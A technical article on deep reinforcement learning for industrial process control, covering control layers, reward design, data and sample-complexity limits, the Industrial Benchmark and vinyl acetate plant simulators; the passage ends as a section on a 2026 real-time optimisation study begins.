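# Deep reinforcement learning for industrial control: data needs, reward design and safe exploration

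## How a learning controller works in a plant

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) trains a neural network to control something by trial and error. The network takes in measurements and outputs an action. A number called the reward scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward over time. Deep RL has had well-known successes in robotics, autonomous driving and the training of language models. Chemical engineers have been trying it on reactors, distillation columns and production schedules for about a decade. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work.

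Learning by trial is hard in a plant. Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, point out that chemical processes respond more slowly than robots, that experiments often require stopping production, and that bulk chemical plants' profit margins are too thin to absorb the loss. A bad trial can also cause harm more serious than financial loss.

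### The layers of control

A cooled tank reactor illustrates most of the main ideas. Chemical A flows into a stirred tank and turns into chemical B, giving off heat that water in a coil carries away. The reaction rate rises exponentially with temperature, but the cooling rises only in proportion to the temperature difference between the tank and the water. So over part of the temperature range, a small rise in temperature increases the heat released more than the heat removed, and the tank gets hotter still.

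In December 2007, a runaway reaction caused a reactor to explode at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida. The explosion killed four people and injured 32, according to the official US investigation, CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009). The cooling had probably failed because of a blocked pipe or a faulty valve, according to EHS Today's *CSB: Inadequate Reactor Cooling System Likely Culprit in T2 Explosion*. A second, unwanted reaction began above 390 °F (about 199 °C), slightly hotter than normal production, and the reactor burst about ten minutes after the first report of trouble.

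In normal operation, a sensor measures the tank's temperature and a valve sets the flow of cooling water. A PID loop compares the temperature with a target, called the setpoint, and moves the valve according to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Himmel and colleagues call this the regulatory layer, and it acts within seconds. Loops can also be nested. In the polymerisation reactor of *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), a slow outer loop controls the reactor temperature by adjusting the setpoints of two much faster loops, one for the water jacket and one for an external heat exchanger.

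In many plants an operator chooses the setpoints. In others, a computer chooses them using model predictive control (MPC). It uses a model of the process to find the best series of moves over a set period ahead, within stated limits. It applies only the first move, then measures again and repeats the calculation. A layer above MPC, called real-time optimisation, may use prices and a model of the plant to calculate the most profitable steady operating point every few hours or days.

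Equipment separate from the controller protects against accidents. An interlock blocks an action or shuts the reactor down when a limit is reached, whatever the controller is doing. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, an equipment maker's introduction, places automated shutdown after process design, normal operation and basic control, and before relief valves, dikes and emergency response. Under HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, inspectors of major-hazard sites in Britain look for evidence that the site has allocated its safety functions to appropriate layers such as these.

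Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems*, a post on an engineers' forum, adds the condition that failures of the ordinary control system should not trigger the protective system more often than its designers anticipated. A learning controller that regularly drifts up to the trip temperature and relies on the shutdown to end each excursion breaks that condition, even if every shutdown works.

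### Where the network can sit

The network controls the process most directly at the bottom layer, where it replaces the PID loop and moves the valve itself. The potential benefit is greatest here because the network can react to every disturbance. But a wrong output reaches the process within seconds, and the only remaining safeguards are the interlocks and physical protection. Some designs keep part of the old loop. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the network uses current measurements to compute a target for the control input, and a conventional PI controller (a PID loop without the rate-of-change term) drives the difference between the actual input and that target to zero.

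A network can instead choose setpoints and leave the valves to PID loops. The loops still reject disturbances, and engineers can clamp the setpoint to a range they trust. Errors also develop more slowly, which gives people time to notice them. However, a PID loop will track a dangerous setpoint as closely as a safe one. At T2, the margin between normal production and the second reaction was small, so a clamp would have to be tight to help.

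Setpoint selection does not always need reinforcement learning. Bloor and colleagues note in their tutorial that when the process settles much faster than prices change, each choice of setpoint is a separate optimisation problem that simpler methods can solve. Reinforcement learning is useful when the process responds about as slowly as prices change, for instance when electricity prices shift while the reactor is still responding to the last setpoint change.

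The network has the least authority when it only recommends setpoints, which an operator accepts or refuses. The safety this adds depends on whether the operator has time to judge each recommendation and enough information to see what is wrong with it. An operator who accepts everything adds no protection compared with connecting the network directly. Nobody can review a valve movement every few seconds, so this arrangement suits slower decisions.

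### The reactor as a decision problem

Before training a network, engineers have to write the control task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward and a discount factor. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024), a collection of simulated control problems, does this for the cooled reactor.

The controller measures the state, which consists of the concentration of A, the temperature in the tank and the current setpoint for the concentration. The action is the temperature of the cooling water, from 295 to 302 kelvin. In a real plant, a valve or a further loop would have to deliver that temperature. A run lasts 25 minutes and has 60 steps, so the controller acts every 25 seconds. The reward at each step is minus the squared gap between the concentration and its setpoint, after rescaling, so the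 highest possible reward is zero.

The Markov assumption is that the present state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. This can fail in a real plant. If the analyser reports the concentration several minutes late, or nobody measures it at all, two situations that give the controller identical inputs can develop differently. One remedy is to include recent measurements and actions in the state.

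A policy is the rule that maps a state to an action, here a neural network. Its aim is to maximise the return, the sum of all later rewards with a discount for delay:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma), which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the controller gives to future rewards. For a process that runs indefinitely, it must be below 1 to keep the sum of rewards finite. With steps of 25 seconds, an event ten minutes away, roughly the time the T2 crew had, is 24 steps ahead. It counts for about 79 per cent of its full weight at γ = 0.99 and about 8 per cent at γ = 0.9.

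A value function estimates the return. V gives the expected return from a state under a given policy, and Q gives the expected return from taking a particular action in that state and following the policy afterwards. With an accurate Q for the best policy, the controller only has to choose the action with the highest Q in each state.

### One value update

Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms, builds these estimates from single steps of experience. The tutorial by Bloor and colleagues writes it in terms of costs to minimise; with rewards to maximise, the signs flip and the rule is:

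Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s and a are the state and action, r is the reward that followed, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over all actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far one observation shifts the estimate.

Suppose the concentration of A is 0.80 and the setpoint is 0.85. The tank is too hot and is consuming too much A, so the controller sends in colder water, at 296 kelvin. Its estimate of Q for that choice is −0.080. After 25 seconds the concentration has risen to 0.82. The gap is now 0.03, a tenth of the permitted range of 0.7 to 1.0, and the reward is the negative square of that fraction, −0.01. Suppose also that the best action in the new state has an estimated value of −0.050, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.2.

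Based on the new evidence, the value of choosing colder water in this state is −0.01 + 0.9 × (−0.050) = −0.055, which is 0.025 higher than the old estimate of −0.080. The algorithm raises its estimate by a fifth of that difference, or 0.005, to −0.075.

The calculation uses the estimated value of the next state in place of the unknown future, so it can be done before the run ends. Repeating it passes information back to earlier steps. Once a state close to runaway has a very low value, the actions that lead to it lose value, and then so do the actions before those. This works only if the training data contain the bad outcome, or something close enough to it, and the reward penalizes it.

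A table of Q values would need a row for every combination of concentration and temperature. Deep RL replaces the table with a neural network, which estimates values for new states by generalising from the states it was trained on. Choosing the best action still requires comparing all of them, so the simplest deep algorithms work with a small set of actions. Most process-control studies use actor-critic methods, which train two networks together. The critic estimates value, and the actor learns to output a continuous action that the critic scores highly.

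In PC-Gym, Bloor and colleagues trained three such algorithms on the simulated reactor for 50,000 steps each (about two weeks of plant time) and compared them with an MPC controller that had a perfect model and perfect knowledge of the state. All three followed the setpoint changes. The MPC controller scored highest, as expected given those advantages, and DDPG came closest. Another algorithm, PPO, settled slightly off target at two of the three setpoints. A PID loop corrects such an offset with a term for the accumulated error, which keeps adjusting the output until the gap closes. Standard reinforcement learning has no such term and does not guarantee stability.

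The reward in this test also had no term for the reactor's temperature and, as configured, no penalty for abrupt changes in the cooling water. Leaving these out is reasonable in a benchmark, but both would matter in a plant. A reward that omits something important can give bad operation a high score.

### Learning by trying

A controller that always takes the action it currently rates highest (exploitation) may never discover a better one, so learning algorithms also make it try uncertain actions to learn from them (exploration). A common method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action with a small fixed probability and the highest-rated action otherwise. On the reactor, a probability of 5 per cent would mean about 170 random cooling-water settings a day. Other algorithms add noise to the chosen action, which keeps the trials near familiar behaviour but teaches the controller less about actions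 far from it. Constraints can rule out some trials, provided engineers know in advance which ones are dangerous.

Control engineers faced this conflict long before deep learning. In 1960 the Soviet theorist Alexander Feldbaum described what he called dual control, in which a controller must regulate a system with unknown characteristics as well as current knowledge allows, while also investigating it to improve later control. Investigating the system can interfere with regulating it, because a probing signal disturbs the process the controller is trying to hold steady. Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming, which works backwards from future outcomes, can in principle find the best compromise, but the computation is usually impractical, so engineers use approximations. An ideal dual controller probes only when the expected benefit outweighs the disturbance, whereas epsilon-greedy takes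 random actions regardless of the reactor's state.

Learning can happen during operation or before it. In online learning, the controller acts, observes the result and updates itself, so acting on a wrong estimate tends to reveal the error. Offline RL uses only recorded data. This avoids disturbing the plant, but the data cover only the actions of the behaviour policy, meaning the operators or controllers who were running the plant at the time. If they never sent in water at 296 kelvin when the tank was hot, the network has to estimate the result without data, and an algorithm that looks for the highest estimate will tend to select overestimates. Fouling or redesign may also have changed the plant since the data were recorded. Engineers sometimes use "offline" more loosely, for any training before deployment. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*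 uses the word this way for a network that trains first on a mechanistic model of the reactor and then continues to learn from real process data.

Algorithms also differ in what they learn. Model-free methods, such as Q-learning, learn values or a policy directly from experience, without learning to predict the next temperature. Model-based methods learn to make such predictions and use them to plan or to generate artificial experience. This reduces the number of real trials, but errors in the model pass into the policy. Both terms describe the algorithm, not the source of its experience. The PC-Gym algorithms are all model-free, yet they trained entirely in a simulator built from reactor equations that someone had to write.

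A learning controller's score means little for a real plant until we know where the data came from, who bears the consequences of exploration, and what the reward leaves out.

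## The Industrial Benchmark: how much experience deep RL needs

The cooled reactor in PC-Gym is a small control problem, with one action and three measured state values. Turbines and chemical plants have more controls, slower responses and many conditions that no sensor measures. *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* (Hein, Depeweg and colleagues, 2017) presents a free simulation with these difficulties, called the Industrial Benchmark. The team, most of whom worked at Siemens, drew on their experience with gas and wind turbines.

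The benchmark's designers wanted the search for a good policy to be about as hard as finding valve settings for a gas turbine, or blade angles and rotor speeds for a wind turbine, but they did not copy any particular machine.

### Inside the benchmark

The controller adjusts three variables, velocity, gain and shift, each on a scale from 0 to 100. At every step it can change velocity by up to 1 point, gain by up to 10 and shift by up to 5.75, so moving velocity across its full range takes 100 steps. A fourth variable, the load, is external, like the demand on a power station or the wind on a turbine. Hein and colleagues call it the setpoint, although no variable in their benchmark has to track it.

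Two further readings, consumption (c) and fatigue (f), determine the reward:

r = −c − 3f

Raising velocity or gain increases consumption and reduces fatigue. At a load of 50, with both controls at 0, the benchmark's formulas give an operating cost of about 3 and a basic fatigue of 300. With both at 100, basic fatigue falls to 0 but the operating cost rises to about 1,800. The best settings lie between these extremes and depend on the load.

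Each consumption reading includes a weighted average of the operating cost from five to nine steps earlier, with the heaviest weight on the cost seven steps back. Consumption also includes a penalty that depends on how shift has moved recently. A controller minimizes this penalty by moving shift up and down in a regular cycle, so no fixed setting of the three controls is optimal. Finally, the benchmark adds random noise whose standard deviation grows with consumption, from 3 when consumption is 100 to 7 when it is 300.

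Two hidden variables that affect fatigue build up during operation. Once either passes a threshold, it grows by 10 per cent a step, up to a cap, and fatigue jumps to a higher level. In a sample run with random actions, this growth began after about 80 steps.

The full state consists of 20 variables, but the controller receives only six. The other 14 are the nine previous operating costs, three variables that track the shift cycle and two that influence fatigue. In a companion study, *Batch Reinforcement Learning on the Industrial Benchmark*, Hein, Udluft and colleagues (2017) trained networks to predict the benchmark's behaviour. They partly made up for the hidden variables by giving the networks data from the previous 30 steps to predict consumption and the previous 10 to predict fatigue.

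### A PID controller with settings from deep RL

Engineers at Liveline Technologies, a company that uses artificial intelligence to automate manufacturing, tested a conventional control loop together with deep RL on the benchmark (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026, *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The loop adjusted velocity, and deep RL found values for gain and shift.

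They changed the task first. In their version the setpoint is a target for velocity, which starts at 50 and should reach 70. They also replaced the reward, arguing that one made only of costs encourages a controller to do nothing. In the new reward the distance from the target dominates:

r = −[ ((target − velocity) / 10)² + 0.005c + 0.005f ]

At the start, the 20-point gap lowers the reward by 4 points per step, while a consumption of 100 lowers it by half a point. The task and reward differ from those in the 2017 version, so the scores are not comparable.

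Gu and colleagues trained the algorithms SAC, TD3 and DDPG from scratch 50 times each. Each run had 10,000 steps of random actions followed by 25,000 steps of learning. They scored each trained network on a single 200-step test. SAC's scores varied widely. TD3 and DDPG either solved the task or failed badly, depending on the random numbers at the start of training. One failed TD3 run drove velocity to 100 instead of 70.

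The best TD3 network lowered gain and raised shift as much as the commands allowed. For the hybrid controller, the engineers fixed the two commands at those limits and tuned a PI loop for velocity by trying 100 combinations of its two parameters. The hybrid scored −203.46 and the best TD3 network −204.92. A PI loop tuned the same way, but with the gain and shift commands left at neutral, scored −291.56.

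So nearly all of the improvement over the plain loop came from two constant commands at the ends of their ranges. Trying a few extreme settings might also have found them, but Gu and colleagues report no such search, so their result does not show that deep RL was necessary. The hybrid is also reliable only with the right constants, which came from the best of 50 training runs. TD3 used 1.75 million steps, counting the failed runs. A failed run wastes only computing time in a simulator, but in a plant it would mean months of bad operation.

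### Why learning takes so many steps

Deep RL algorithms can need millions of interactions, according to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that includes particle accelerator control. Several causes combine to create this need, and most of them are present in the Industrial Benchmark.

Delay makes it hard to tell which action earned a reward. If the controller raises velocity, the extra cost begins to appear about five steps later and takes several more steps to appear in full. By then the controller has changed all three controls several more times, and the effects of these changes can't be separated using a single record. The algorithm needs many sequences in which different actions follow the same rise in velocity, so that the effects of those later actions average out. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes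 the influence of such an action as faint by the time the reward arrives. Q-learning makes the problem harder because each update passes information back by only one step, so information about a cost that arrives seven steps late has to pass through seven estimates.

Each extra variable multiplies the number of possible combinations of values. With ten levels for each of the benchmark's six visible variables, there are a million combinations, before counting the hidden variables. If each of the three controls can go up, go down or stay unchanged, there are 27 possible actions in each combination. A real distillation column may have hundreds of state variables, as Bloor and colleagues note. A neural network can learn without data from every combination, but it needs examples from enough of them to learn how they differ.

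Because of noise, the algorithm has to sample the same situation repeatedly. Suppose that true consumption is about 100, where the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and that two settings differ by 1 point. It takes 72 readings of each setting to bring the standard error of the difference down to half a point. If the difference were half as large, the same relative precision would take 288 readings of each. The last small improvements in a policy therefore need the most data.

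Deep RL also trains its value estimates on other estimates, like the −0.050 in the reactor example. An error in one state's estimate passes into the estimate for the state before it, and choosing the highest estimate favours those that are too high. When the estimate for a later state changes, the estimates for earlier states have to change too.

This can ruin a policy that was already good. In their batch study, Hein and colleagues ran a Q-learning method called NFQ for 200 rounds on the same 100,000 recorded steps. The last round's policy would have given only bad results, so they had to test the policy from every round on a learned model of the benchmark and keep the best. TD3 reduces the optimism by training two critics and using the lower of their estimates, but many of Gu and colleagues' TD3 runs still failed.

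Old data also lose value as the policy changes. Algorithms such as PPO estimate how to improve the current policy from actions that policy took, so they discard the data after a few updates and collect more. SAC, TD3 and DDPG need less new data because they keep past steps in a replay buffer and learn from each one many times. But a buffer filled by early, poor policies contains little about the states a better policy would visit.

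The amount of training can differ greatly between algorithms. In *To Learn or Not to Learn*, Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) trained controllers for a simulated stirred-tank reactor, using 300,000 steps for SAC and 3,000,000 for PPO.

Rare faults hardly appear in the data. A plant that records a step every five minutes produces about 105,000 steps a year. If a cooling fault occurs once a year on average, there is a 37 per cent chance that a given year contains none. Even one example would not be enough to learn a response from, given the delays and noise. More examples would take years to collect, and a plant cannot safely cause a runaway like the one at T2 Laboratories to obtain training data.

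### A bound for a finite problem

For a simplified problem, theorists have worked out how the number of samples has to grow. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, showed that, up to constants and logarithms, a simple method needs

N ≈ |S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

samples to estimate the value of every action in every state. Here |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest error allowed in any value.

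The factor |S||A| is there because every pair of state and action needs its own data. The ε² comes from noise and means that halving the error takes four times as many samples. The third power of 1/(1 − γ) can be written as H³, where H is roughly the number of steps that the controller looks ahead. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, H is also the highest possible value.

With n samples of a pair, the estimate of the average next value could be off by about H/√n. Over H steps, these errors can add up to H²/√n. Setting this total equal to ε gives n = H⁴/ε². Azar and colleagues improved on this by noticing that the uncertainty cannot be that large at every step, because the total reward only ranges from 0 to H. The accumulated error is then about H^1.5/√n, so each pair needs H³/ε² samples.

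Take a problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.99. There are 10,000 pairs, H is 100, and values run from 0 to 100. Suppose that an error of 10 is acceptable, a tenth of the scale. Then

N ≈ 10,000 × 1,000,000 / 100 = 10⁸

or 10,000 samples of each pair. This is a small problem by industrial standards. Three measurements with ten levels each already make 1,000 states.

The original theorem covers only errors below 1. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, extended the result to the whole range, including the error of 10 used here, and to finding a good policy as well as good values. They also proved that no method that fixes in advance how many samples to take of each pair can do better in the worst case, up to constant factors. With the constants in their bound, a guarantee that holds with 95 per cent probability takes about 2 × 10¹² samples in this example. Such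 constants come from the method of proof, so they poorly predict how many samples an algorithm would use in practice. According to *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), finding a meaningful policy in the worst case is impossible with fewer than about |S||A|/(1 − γ) samples, which is a million here.

All these results assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards within a known range. They also assume a generative model, which returns an independent result for any state and action on request. A simulator can do this, but a real plant has to reach a state before anyone can try an action in it. Reaching the state might take hours, or the state might be dangerous.

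### Why a real process may need less

The bound must also hold for problems in which data from one state gives no information about any other. Physical processes are more regular than that. A reactor at 350 kelvin behaves much like one at 351, and colder cooling water removes more heat at both temperatures. One sample therefore gives information about many neighbouring states, and a network that learns the pattern can be trained without sampling every one.

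The Industrial Benchmark has 20 state values, so a table with only ten levels for each would need 10²⁰ rows. Yet Hein and colleagues obtained decent policies from 100,000 random steps with all three methods they tried. The best results came from a method that used the learned model to search for a good series of actions at every step, much as MPC does.

Engineers can also build in what they already know. Bloor and colleagues describe a controller whose policy network contains the structure of a PID loop, so training does not have to discover feedback from scratch. This improved data efficiency. For batch processes, they describe a form of Q-learning that replaces the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model suited to small datasets, and trains it on a varied selection of the data. This method learned from fewer samples than a standard deep Q-network. Training can also start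 from a network already trained on a similar machine or a cruder simulator.

Sometimes an approximate model of the process is enough, and there is no need to learn a policy. Schulte and colleagues propose checking this before training. They first simulate two MPC controllers, one using the available model and one given every disturbance in advance. If perfect knowledge barely improves the result, deep RL can add little. Otherwise, they check whether the model's errors are random or follow a pattern that an algorithm could learn.

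### From steps to years

A step lasts about as long as the process takes to respond, so the same number of steps can cover very different amounts of time. In *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026), a controller for a fusion device trained for just over a million steps of one millisecond each, or about 17 minutes of device operation. The simulator ran a million steps in 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics card.

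Many plant variables change far more slowly. At one step every five minutes, or 288 a day, a million steps take about 9.5 years. Even a standard exercise with few variables, balancing a pole on a moving cart, took roughly 24,000 to 37,000 steps in *NFQ2.0* (2025), which used an updated version of the batch study's method. The table converts these and other training runs to this five-minute rate.

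| Training run | Steps | Time at one step every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, *NFQ2.0* | 24,000–37,000 | 3 to 4 months |
| Industrial Benchmark, one run, Gu and colleagues | 35,000 | 4 months |
| Industrial Benchmark, recorded batch, Hein and colleagues | 100,000 | 11 months |
| Stirred-tank reactor, SAC, Schulte and colleagues | 300,000 | 2.9 years |
| Industrial Benchmark, all 50 TD3 runs, Gu and colleagues | 1,750,000 | 17 years |
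| Stirred-tank reactor, PPO, Schulte and colleagues | 3,000,000 | 29 years |
| Finite example, before constants and logarithms | 100,000,000 | 950 years |

The reactor in Schulte and colleagues' test takes one step a minute. At that rate, SAC would need about seven months and PPO almost six years. Even the shorter runs would be hard to accept in production. A single run by Gu and colleagues begins with 10,000 random actions, which at five minutes each would mean operating a plant at random for about 35 days.

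Recording data more often does not solve the problem. If the controller acts twice as often but its horizon stays the same in hours, the horizon contains twice as many steps. By the bound above, reaching the same accuracy as a share of the scale then takes twice as many samples. Each sample takes half the time, so the total time stays the same. Training in a good simulator avoids the wait, but such simulators are rare for real systems, according to *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

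### What years of sensor records leave out

Many plants already have ten years of readings, which at one every five minutes comes to more than a million rows. That may still not be enough to train on, because operators may have tried only a few ways of running the plant in that time.

When a PID loop controls the cooled reactor well, the tank stays within a degree or two of its setpoint, and the cooling water stays between, say, 298 and 300 kelvin. A million rows of this data cover only that small region, with nothing about water at 295 kelvin or a tank ten degrees too hot. Storing a reading every second instead would produce a million rows in under 12 days, but nearly all of them would be copies of their neighbours.

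The loop also distorts the data it produces. It sends in colder water when the tank is hot, so cold water and high temperatures appear together in the records. An algorithm that treats this correlation as causal would learn that cold water heats the tank. Learning the real effect of cooling requires data in which the cooling changes for reasons other than the temperature. Most data from real systems come from loops like this one, as *A hybrid learning method for system identification and optimal control* (2020) points out, and models trained only on such data predict poorly when the control inputs follow a new pattern.

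Control engineers call the missing property persistent excitation, which means that the inputs keep varying enough to show how the process responds. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) adds that even informative data can become outdated. In its example of a sugar mill, a new controller changed the plant's behaviour so much that data from earlier operation were no longer relevant to modelling the plant or designing the next controller. A learning controller that works well would likewise make the data it learned from outdated.

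The random data in the batch study avoid these problems because every control moved independently of the readings. Hein and colleagues consider such data unrealistic for industry and suggest testing with data from a safe but mediocre behaviour policy with limited randomness. This leaves large parts of the state space without data, and how well an algorithm can improve on the policy depends on how it treats those parts (see "Data centre cooling: learning from recorded operation").

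Old records can still contain useful stretches, such as start-ups, changes of product and manual interventions. *Hierarchical Multilabel Segmentation for System Identification Using Historical Data* (Manikandan and Rengaswamy, 2019) presents a way to find them among long periods of insignificant variation, disturbances and interruptions. Engineers can instead move the controls on purpose and record what happens. Such tests take time and may cost more than they are worth, and *Analysis of the Informative Data of Industrial Data-Based Modelling* (Yuan, Xu and Liang, 2019) notes that plants may restrict or forbid them for reasons of safety and product quality.

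## A simulated vinyl acetate plant: replacing plant data with a model

A simulator can supply the data that plant records lack. Engineers can start it from any state, let a controller exceed any operating limit, and reset it. But training produces a policy that is good for the simulator, which may differ from the plant in ways nobody has noticed, a difference known as the sim-to-real gap. Several groups have trained controllers on simulations of vinyl acetate production, and a recent study of the same process shows how far an accurate-looking model can mislead an optimiser.

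### The process and its simulator

Vinyl acetate is a liquid that manufacturers turn into polymers for glues and paints. Ethylene, oxygen and acetic acid vapour react to form vinyl acetate and water. A side reaction burns some of the ethylene to carbon dioxide. Both reactions release heat, which boiler water carries away as steam.

Only about 5 per cent of the gas leaving the reactor is vinyl acetate, according to *Applications of Vinyl Acetate Monomer (VAM) Plant Model* by Omata, Ootakara and colleagues. Coolers condense it along with water and leftover acid, and a distillation column separates out the vinyl acetate. The plant sends unreacted ethylene, oxygen and acid back to the start, so a change in one unit can pass through all the others and later affect that unit again.

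The process also has strict limits. Oxygen must stay below 8 per cent of the gas everywhere in the pipes, because of the risk of explosion. The compressor must keep running while any oxygen remains. The hottest point of the reactor must stay above 130 °C, or acetic acid may condense. The product may contain at most 150 parts per million of acid.

Omata and colleagues built their plant model in Visual Modeler, a commercial simulator that companies also use to train operators. It calculates temperatures, pressures and flows from physical equations. The simulated plant has 109 sensors and 26 PID loops, and it can reproduce 36 malfunctions, such as pump failures and heavy rain. Its designers acknowledge that the standard loops are not optimal, so a learning controller may outperform them only because their settings are poor.

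### How FKDPP learns

Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for plants with many sensors and valves. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, developed it with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018 and first applied it to a vinyl acetate plant model, according to Yokogawa (2022).

A kernel is a formula for how similar two states are. A common choice is

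k(s, s′) = exp(−‖s − s′‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states, after rescaling the measurements, and σ is a width that the engineer chooses. Identical states score 1, states one width apart score 0.61, and states three widths apart score 0.01. The algorithm estimates the value of an action in a new state mainly from its results in similar states. This lets it generalise, as a neural network does, but the engineer decides in advance what counts as similar.

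A kernel model grows with the data, and Barreto, Precup and Pineau (2014) point out in *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* that large problems therefore require too much computation. Comparing 10,000 recorded states with one another means calculating 100 million kernel values. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) studied the whole vinyl acetate plant in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, so they used an approximation called Fastfood, which describes each state by a fixed number of random features. They named this version FFDPP.

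"Factorial" refers to the actions. If a controller can lower, hold or raise each of 26 setpoints, it has 3²⁶, or about 2.5 trillion, possible combinations at every step. A factorised policy chooses the move for each setpoint separately, given the state of the plant, so it has only 26 × 3 = 78 options to evaluate. However, it may miss moves that work only together. For example, if raising either of two feeds alone upsets the reactor but raising both increases production, a policy that evaluates each feed separately may never raise either.

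Dynamic policy programming limits how much the policy changes at each update. A greedy algorithm switches completely to whichever action has the highest estimate, even if the estimate is mostly noise. Dynamic policy programming instead maximises estimated value minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy, which leads to the rule

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) × exp(η Q(s, a))

Here π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and η (eta) sets the size of the change. Suppose that lowering, holding and raising a setpoint each have a probability of one third, and that the latest estimate for raising it is 1 point higher than for the other two. With η = 0.5, the probability of raising it increases to 45 per cent. If that estimate was wrong and the next one is 1 point lower than for the others, the probability returns to one third. If the advantage is real and appears in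 ten updates in a row, the probability reaches about 99 per cent. Random errors therefore tend to cancel out, which matters most when there are few samples.

Zhu and colleagues tested FFDPP on a commercial simulator of the process, without giving it the model's equations. FFDPP learned a stable policy that increased production and performed about as well as an advanced model-based controller. However, engineers still had to know the process well enough to write the simulator's equations.

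Yokogawa lists a small number of learning trials among FKDPP's benefits but gives no figure, so it cannot be compared with the training runs on the Industrial Benchmark. A count of trials may also exclude the runs engineers use to find suitable settings for the algorithm. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, a follow-up study on the vinyl acetate process, attributes much of the time needed to set up reinforcement learning to this trial and error. It proposes more cautious updates that still improve the policy when the settings are poor.

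FKDPP and FFDPP use kernels instead of a deep network, so they are not deep RL, and the survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) describes FFDPP separately from deep methods. But a policy trained in a simulator inherits the simulator's errors whatever kind of function represents it. Deep RL also uses small policy changes. PPO, one of the algorithms in the PC-Gym test, limits how much each update changes the policy, because a small change to a network's parameters can alter its behaviour drastically.

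### Deep networks on the same process

In *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures using Knowledge, Dynamic Simulation and Deep Reinforcement*, Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2019) used PPO to recover from a fault in the ethylene supply. The supply pressure jumped to 120 per cent of normal, and the controller had to keep the pressure in the acid vaporiser at 784 kilopascals. The network read seven measurements and changed one setpoint every minute for 30 minutes. The reward at each step was 1 at the target pressure and fell to 0 at a deviation of 20 kilopascals.

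With its usual setpoint, the PID loop had not settled after 30 minutes, whereas the trained network restored the pressure within a few minutes. This comparison favours the network because it was trained on the same fault, while the loop used its standard settings. Kubosawa and colleagues then varied the size, speed and timing of the pressure change between runs. Rewards still rose during training, but they report no PID result for this harder task.

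In *Controlling the Production Load of a Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant*, Hashimoto, Onishi and colleagues ran a larger test that gave the network all 109 sensor readings. They used SAC to train it to move production to a target level by adjusting one setpoint for steam pressure and one for oxygen. The network acted every 30 minutes for up to 30 hours, and a run ended immediately if it broke a safety limit.

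The network scored well early in training but then got much worse. Hashimoto and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to a narrow set of situations because every run started from the same steady state. When they added random rain to the simulation, which cools the plant's heaters, training became stable. The network learned to send more steam to the distillation column when rain began, which the simulator's manual also recommends.

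Hashimoto and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety of states that the rain produced. That is plausible, but in the rain runs they also let the network control the steam flow to the column for the first time, which may account for some of the improvement. They tested the network only on the kind of disturbance it had trained on, and they note that a real plant also requires safe behaviour under unfamiliar disturbances.

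### How an optimiser exploits model error

Optimisation makes model errors more harmful because it searches for the highest predicted reward, which may come from a good action or from an error in the model. The errors would do limited harm if they were spread evenly over the states that a controller visits.

Suppose a model predicts the profit of 100 settings, and each prediction has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. One setting actually earns 108 and the other 99 earn 100 each. The highest prediction among those 99 will be about 112 on average, because of error alone. The optimiser will choose one of them about four times in five, and the plant will earn 100 instead of the predicted 112 or more. Adding more settings that earn 100 makes this worse, even though the model is just as accurate for each one.

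At every step, training searches for actions that earn more reward in the simulator. If the simulator underestimates how hot the reactor gets under some unusual combination of feeds, a policy rewarded for production will move towards that combination. Simulator errors can also lead the policy to break constraints. Because oxygen speeds up production, a policy that does well in the simulator may hold the oxygen concentration at 7.9 per cent, just below the limit. If the simulator underestimates the concentration by 0.3 percentage points, the real plant will be at 8.2 per cent, which is over the limit.

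Offline RL has a similar problem when it overestimates the value of actions missing from the records (see "Data centre cooling: learning from recorded operation"). Unlike the records, a simulator returns a result for any action, but that result is not evidence that the plant would respond the same way.

### False peaks in a vinyl acetate model

*A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings, August 2026) measured how much this can cost in real-time optimisation, which looks for the most profitable steady settings. The study used models learned from data but did not involve reinforcement learning. Its plant was a simplified set of equations for the vinyl acetate process, so the most profitable settings were known. The optimiser could adjust three feed rates, the share of gas to recycle and the reactor temperature.

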